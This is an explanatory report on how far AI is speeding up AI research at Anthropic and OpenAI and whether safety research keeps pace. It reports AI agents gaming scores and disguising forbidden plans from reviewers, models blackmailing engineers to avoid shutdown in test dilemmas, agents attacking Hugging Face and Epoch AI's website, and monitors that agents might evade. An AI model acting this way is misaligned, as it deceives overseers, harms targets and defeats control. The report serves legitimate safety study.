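With eight times the code and no change in other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the METR trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long for the same function, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to 2.1-fold. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspected that much of the extra code was also nearly worthless. If half of it is, and the code is 1.5 times as long for the same function, the gain in research output is about 1.6-fold.

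Anthropic also suggested that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes this to mean that Anthropic would be as well off with the model as it would be with no AI but with every employee working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. He considered this very unlikely. Below, we use "researcher speed-up" in this strict sense.

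### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders got a much better look at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, the kind of temptation Dave Karpf had warned about, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

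METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Its main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, so the company made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

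When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Either way, the figure of 1.9 describes one lab, not the whole industry.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, research acceleration is about 1.7.

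Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, so readers can't tell from the assessment whether safety research has gained as much.

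There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In July, Kwa had guessed that AI might double the overall pace of Anthropic's research within the next year or so, and four months later METR's estimate was close to that. METR also based its main figure on the models themselves, which addresses the complaint it made in May about relying on staff surveys.

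### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

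The size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's frontier safety policy of July 2026 treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses it when overall capability is advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation, not extra compute, is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its share filing that it might "imminently meet" this threshold.

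Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. From reading it, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line. The public data is consistent with her view but doesn't prove it, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that earlier models, those of July 15, posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

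### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, and its scores then rose in a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's had. Anthropic may therefore just have got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

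This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 for the whole industry, since the other labs' records would already include the earlier jump. It does not explain why METR, which saw the redacted evidence, still credited AI with most of the current speed-up. But outsiders cannot weigh that evidence against nostalgebraist's account.

Mythos may instead have been a much better model, with the pace of progress barely changing before or after it. Mowshowitz says this view was defensible for anyone who saw only the public models, but the unreleased ones in METR's data count against it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

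### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

Cotra begins with the two sources of a model's capability, training compute and better methods. Anthropic sometimes calls better methods "compute multipliers", because getting twice as much from each chip has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, methods must contribute three to double the total, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to provide two-thirds of progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

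The next step concerns how researchers find better methods. They need compute for experiments as well as their own labour, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. This is the formula Kwa used, with different inputs:

*progress in methods = √(labour × experiment compute)*

She also assumes that experiment compute continues its earlier trend. Labour must then increase by the square of the improvement in methods, which gives a researcher speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

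The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find, since a lab moving at double speed uses up the easier ones twice as quickly. Suppose that at the old pace, the labour needed to keep progress steady doubled every year, and hiring met that need. At twice the pace, the need doubles every six months while hiring grows as before. After half a year, the help from AI would have to be 1.4 times what it was at the start, which brings the total to about 6 to 13 times. Cotra's estimate is "maybe" 10, and she says substantially more or less is plausible.

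A tenfold speed-up in this sense achieves much more than having ten times the staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She notes that Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up. That agreement adds little support, because people have judged their own speed badly before.

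Another difficulty is Amdahl's law, which says that the work that stays slow limits the overall speed-up. For researchers to get ten times as much done, at most a tenth of their previous work can still go at its old speed, and if a full tenth does, the rest must be instantaneous. Anthropic says AI at least collaborates in about 90% of its research and development but leads in only 26%, and collaboration under close direction is far from instantaneous. A tenfold increase therefore looks too high unless AI makes up the difference by doing useful work that people never had time for.

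The result also depends heavily on the assumption about experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, doubling progress in methods requires 3.5 times the labour if experiment compute is unchanged, but only twice the labour if experiment compute has also doubled.

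On this account, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%. AI arguably contributed indirectly to the rest, since the extra compute may have been worth buying only because AI could use it. Tadepalli favours rules on research compute because a regulator could limit compute even if it couldn't limit AI's help.

The table shows the results of Cotra's first two steps with different starting points. The calculation assumes that methods previously accounted for half of all progress, and it doesn't include the effect of new ideas becoming harder to find.

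| Total speed-up | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI | Required speed-up in methods | Required researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Cotra's starting point) | All | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.9 (METR, Anthropic only) | 80% | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 1.4 (METR, all developers) | 50% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |

Modest changes in the measurements reduce the estimated speed-up from ninefold to twofold. Even a twofold speed-up would greatly change how research works, but it is far less than doing ten days of work in one day.

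### OpenAI's pretraining record

During pretraining, the first stage of training, large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In November 2026, OpenAI provided a different kind of measurement when Pachocki (2026) published a record of how well its models do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed it as a shared measure for pacing and acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

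The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average the results. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a typical probability of 37%) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40%) on a set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on, where lower is better. A later model, at about 0.76 (47%), began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

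Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five and a half months at the new one.

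This doesn't mean OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because the company was improving its models mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Almost any renewed progress in pretraining would look dramatic next to such a slow period.

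gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an ordinary explanation for the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In the spring of 2026 it released a model that one of its leaders described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Fixing the old problems, applying two years of human ideas and using compute that had built up in the meantime could together produce a sharp drop without much help from AI. If this is right, the pace should slacken once OpenAI has used up the backlog, so the next few models will be a useful test.

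The data are also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Broader indices of capability do not show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on December 5 to explain the gap between perplexity and measures of capability. They suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a model that predicts text better may not gain as much from writing out a long answer.

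Loss also omits everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. This makes OpenAI's loss record useful for testing nostalgebraist's theory, because a late start on reasoning training could explain Anthropic's benchmark scores but not a fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Something else sped up progress at OpenAI, whether that was AI's help or the backlog gw describes.

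### When acceleration compounds

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace could also hold steady, or fall back as research gets harder.

Whether AI progress speeds up depends partly on the returns to research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research and each step forward makes them twice as productive. Each step also takes more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If the next step needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes three-quarters as long as the last one, but if it needs three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long. The table starts with a step that takes a year.

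| Research needed for each step, compared with the last | Compute for experiments | Months taken by the first four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | No constraint | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times | No constraint | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times | No constraint | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |
| 1.5 times | Fixed | 12, 12.7, 13.5, 14.3 |

In the top row, the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years. In reality, progress would hit some physical or practical limit, but it could go very far first. In the third row, progress slows even though AI keeps doubling its productivity.

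The bottom row shows the effect of limited experiment compute. It assumes the same returns as the top row, but experiments matter as much as labour and the lab gets no more chips. Doubling the productivity of the AI researchers then makes research only 1.4 times as fast, which isn't enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Better methods can reduce the compute that experiments need, so compute may limit research less than it does in this example. Forecasters have built fuller models of the same loop, but they also have to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find.

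The need for human judgement also limits the speedup. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 5.3, and making it a hundred times faster raises that factor only to 9.2. The limit disappears only if AI takes over that last tenth, which includes deciding what to study and noticing when an approach has failed.

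METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't see the reasons for this conclusion. On judgement, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which they thought might mean such contributions were coming soon. Anthropic's acceleration has therefore come mainly from AI helping people, and nobody has yet seen AI speed up its own development without them.

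### Benchmarks and ordinary diffusion

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that nobody knows how well it applies to more complex work. If Salvaggio is right that recent gains come largely from problems a computer can check, scores on well-specified tasks may rise faster than the ability to handle the vague problems common in research. If models improve mostly at what benchmarks measure, a doubling in the AECI would add less to the next round of research than it seems to. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming less informative because its models already score near the top of many of them.

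Anthropic's record of how much of its research Claude leads is closer to real work than benchmarks are, which resolves part of the doubt about them. Claude's share rose between February and August 2026, and the forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolates from that rise that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027. However, Anthropic rated Claude's share itself, and six months is a short period from which to project a trend.

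Other sceptics expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to rebuild them and retrain their workers. This is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals or government offices, but a weaker one for frontier labs, whose staff start using each new model before its release. But the labs still depend on the rest of the economy, because new data centres take years to build and customers have to buy enough AI to pay for them. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore leave even very fast researchers short of compute for their experiments.

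## Whether safety research is keeping up

Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and METR attributes most of the gain to AI. Safety researchers use the same models, so in principle their work could speed up just as much, but there is far less evidence that it has.

### The hope that AI will speed up both

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps researchers build more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can already trust to help them make the next system safe, and then use that better system to help with the one after it. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or help people restrain it, for example by finding ways to verify agreements between rivals. If capability research gets huge amounts of fast AI labour while safety research still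 depends on a few people working at human speed, he expects disaster unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or people hold capabilities back a great deal.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) aims for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, a nearer goal than aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build this weaker system and use it to help with the rest. Building automated researchers first is therefore feasible whenever the direct approach is, and may be feasible even when it isn't. The argument doesn't show that either approach is feasible. If neither is, Carlsmith thinks automated research could still produce evidence of the danger.

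Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI models are capable enough to transform safety work but can't overpower humanity, given the safeguards around them. If people can slow AI development only briefly, he thinks they should do it then, because an earlier pause would get less help from AI and a later one would rely on models that might already be able to take over. Plan A's long pause, which comes when AI reaches the level of the greatest human experts, follows similar reasoning. Carlsmith admits that the sweet spot may be short or may not exist. He also says that people are right to distrust anyone who plans to race to the brink and stop at the last second.

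### Why safety research may gain less

Automating research requires a way to tell good results from bad ones. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that tries to raise a number, ordinary science, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it. Capability research has many numbers to raise, such as the speed of a training program. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. But some of it is conceptual, and conceptual fields such as philosophy have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first and use it to test ways of checking the conceptual work.

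A reader commenting on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubted that this would close the gap. The reader argued that developers can ultimately judge capability by something as objective as revenue, but alignment only by fallible human opinion.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. They argue that the programme could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

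Researchers can't put a very powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the real case. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in these judgements to be harder to find when an AI makes them than when a person does. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI agent may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

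Agents with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a lab runs five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five share a flaw that makes them miss the fault, because copies of one model designed them, the chance of missing it is at least 5%. This is at least 5,000 times as high, even though each test looks as good as before.

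Other sciences recover from such errors by continuing to experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, a lab might wrongly judge a dangerous model to be safe and release it before anyone found the mistake.

A scheming AI would make matters worse, because it could sabotage safety research or withhold its best ideas while helping fully with capability research. Without scheming, the two fields may differ less, because capability research also involves judgements that are hard to check. This slows its automation too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but he worries that a solution could come too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

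### What automated safety researchers have achieved

Two experiments connected with Anthropic show how far automation had got by 2026. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an open problem in alignment, which is how people could supervise an AI cleverer than themselves. Researchers imitate the situation by having a weak model teach a strong one. Here the weak model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and the strong model had to learn from those judgements. The score was the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

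*gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)*

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% by learning from correct answers, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents recovered 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents did better when each started with a different, loosely described research direction. Without one, they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

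The comparison favoured the agents, which could submit as many answers as they liked to the system that scored them. Some also cheated by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, and others by using the scoring system to work out hidden answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

The results only partly generalized. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The team suspected it had adapted the method badly. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the team's warning that the agents exploit "opportunities unique to the models and datasets they're given".

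Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a stricter design in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic released in August 2026. They chose ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent ways of retraining a small model. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark was hidden from them entirely. Results from several benchmarks were multiplied together, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.

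For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they almost always held when another AI questioned the retrained model in conversation. The researchers collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

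Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Their check for whether the methods made models less capable was also loose, and could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, so some of the methods may have made the models safer partly by making them less useful.

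In a further trial, a model worked on a slightly stronger one, as it would have to in a real safety loop. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the finished Opus 4.8. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. This is the most encouraging result for Carlsmith's hope, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

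The monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of them among the methods the team reported. Most were repeat runs in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final check, so the figure would exclude any cheating it can't recognise. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

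The experiments suggest that AI can already speed up safety research a good deal once people have built a reliable score, which then becomes the slow part. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability as failures become harder to observe. Their agents could test a method in half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. A 48-hour search has time for 96 half-hour experiments in a row, but only one that lasts two days.

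### Training that carries over

Safety training designed by people has improved too. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several labs sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would correct this without simply training the model on the test scenarios. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved when given the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

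| Added training material | Amount, in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better explanations of the ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of those explained examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good conduct helped much less than examples that also gave good reasons for it. The set that helped most for its size showed Claude advising a user who faced a dilemma, even though Claude did not face the dilemma itself. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the team left out the final revision, the misconduct rate rose to 19%.

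Kutasov and colleagues then used a broader automated assessment to see whether the training had improved behaviour in general. The model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on the separate measures. Such training is risky because it can make a test less informative without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

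In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which might have undone them.

According to Anthropic's own summary, quoted in *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to it up to 96% of the time. But Haiku 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the test, and the training data for later models may have included online text about it. The experiments are better evidence because they used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test.

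Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at the same company on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carries over but the obvious approach does not. Their evidence came from older models and one family of misconduct. Researchers still can't reliably predict whether a particular kind of training will carry over.

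Future models may be harder to align than today's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person. He was still very worried about future models.

### Failures in real use

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which showed what could go wrong outside such tests. METR investigated how the agents reasoned and worked together. Amodei cited that investigation when he wrote that they had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He runs a rival company and was arguing for a slowdown, but he urged every lab to act as though the incident had happened to it.

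The incident alarmed Amodei because only the agents' limited abilities seemed to have kept the damage small. If so, a similar incident with agents that are more capable but no better aligned could be a disaster rather than an embarrassment. The incident also revealed a weakness in alignment tests. Many of them examine one model in a short conversation, which can't show how a large group of agents will behave over a long task. In the experiment on ten failures, for example, the audits of each model lasted at most five turns.

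Safety tests can themselves cause incidents, because the agents being tested can reach real targets without a commercial release. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three events in October 2026 in which agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website while another organisation was evaluating the agents' alignment.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. For example, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes. This makes methods that inspect a model's internal activity more urgent, but researchers are still developing and evaluating them.

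### The share of resources that safety gets

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how labs divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, by the company's own estimate, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in one week.

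The figure may understate the effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher who spends a month thinking about a test uses hardly any compute, but agents need chips to run, so compute will matter more as they take over the work. Wen and colleagues say their system turns compute into alignment progress. If safety research is to keep up this way, a small share of the chips will limit how many automated researchers it can run.

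One week is also a small sample, and it predates Amodei's call for pacing. METR's assessment doesn't provide an independent figure, because Anthropic cancelled the planned check. Anthropic's three measurements leave out money and staff. The company moved more than 100 people, about 2% of its workforce, to safety and security in November 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many people already worked in those areas.

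Monitoring models in use also takes compute. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring required about 20% more compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That is a substantial increase, but it can't be added to Anthropic's 6% or compared with it, because monitoring reduces the risk from existing models, whereas safety research is meant to find better methods for the next ones.

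Human attention is even scarcer. Anthropic's systems examined more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000 actions, according to IT之家. Other systems check finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. People see roughly the 50 most serious, or one in 2,000. This works only if the automated reviewers rank the dangerous cases near the top.

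Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used an economic model to study the effect of giving safety research more compute. In the model, a lab divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research delays them, which also gives safety researchers more time but postpones the benefits of better models. In Gan's main example, the best policy that takes compute only from customers, with a larger share for safety early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

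These reductions are large, and taking compute from capability research as well adds less than one percentage point to them. But the calculation depends on an assumption about how much protection each unit of safety compute provides, which nobody has measured. If safety research needs a new idea or a way to check results, extra chips might help much less.

Better records would at least show where the compute goes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each lab log every job on its chips and the job's purpose, then publish the totals. In their illustration, capability research falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20% under pacing. They think thorough audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if a lab tried to deceive the auditors. If that means percentage points, the error would hardly affect the measurement of so large a change, but it could hide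 all of a safety share like Anthropic's. Auditors would also need a rule for work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as training a model to follow instructions, which makes it easier to control and easier to sell.

### What keeping up would mean

The safety margin depends on whether researchers can solve each model's serious problems before a lab builds or uses that model. Safety research could grow as fast as capability research and still fall behind. If a lab doubles its safety and capability budgets, the stronger models may bring problems that are more than twice as hard. But steady progress may be enough if the problems turn out to be easy.

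Suppose each new generation of models brings ten serious problems, and researchers solve all ten in the twelve months before the next generation. AI then makes capability research twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast. Generations now arrive every six months, and researchers solve an average of seven and a half problems in that time. The other two and a half remain unsolved, so ten accumulate over two years, even though a lab could truthfully report throughout that it was solving safety problems faster than ever.

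Nobody can draw up such a list for real models, because researchers don't know all the problems or how hard each will be. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and points out that the existing tools measure failures. A low count of failures is ambiguous. If Anthropic's monitors blocked half as many actions next year, its agents might be behaving better or might have become better at avoiding the monitors. Public incident counts are ambiguous too, since they also depend on how many agents are at work and how openly companies report problems.

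Scores on alignment benchmarks avoid some of these difficulties, and researchers could combine them into an index like the one METR used to measure Anthropic's acceleration. A capability index is useful because a model can't easily solve a difficult problem by accident or pretence. But a model that recognises an alignment test can behave well in it and badly elsewhere, and a lab can raise the score by training on similar cases, as happened with Sonnet 4.5. An index of known failures would also leave out failures that first appear in a stronger model.

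The difficulty affects what researchers choose to study. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) reports that the team now prefers practical problems on which it can measure its progress. Anthropic's team has similarly moved towards work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Both changes make sense while models are misbehaving in real use, but they leave fewer people in those teams working on the deeper understanding that might matter most for superintelligence and on which progress is hardest to show.

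The most useful measure would be a reliable estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues want an automated research programme to produce. A lab could then decide how much risk it would accept and wait until the estimate fell below that level. Weather forecasters know their probabilities are reliable because it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance. Labs would struggle to check their estimates this way because they release only a few frontier models a year and may record a model that schemes successfully as safe.

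## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

A lab might give up its safety margin to stay ahead of a rival, even if it could measure that margin exactly. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice, in which each lab does what serves it best given what the others do. They look for an equilibrium, where no lab would gain by changing course alone. Because researchers have to assume how dangerous AI is, the models can't establish the level of danger, but they can help explain when competition leads labs to take risks that all of them would rather avoid.

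### How a small lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster.

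A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with one ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only by going just below *s − Δ*, and its AI then works with roughly that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore undercut the leader when:

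*s − Δ > s(1 − e)*, which simplifies to *s > Δ/e*

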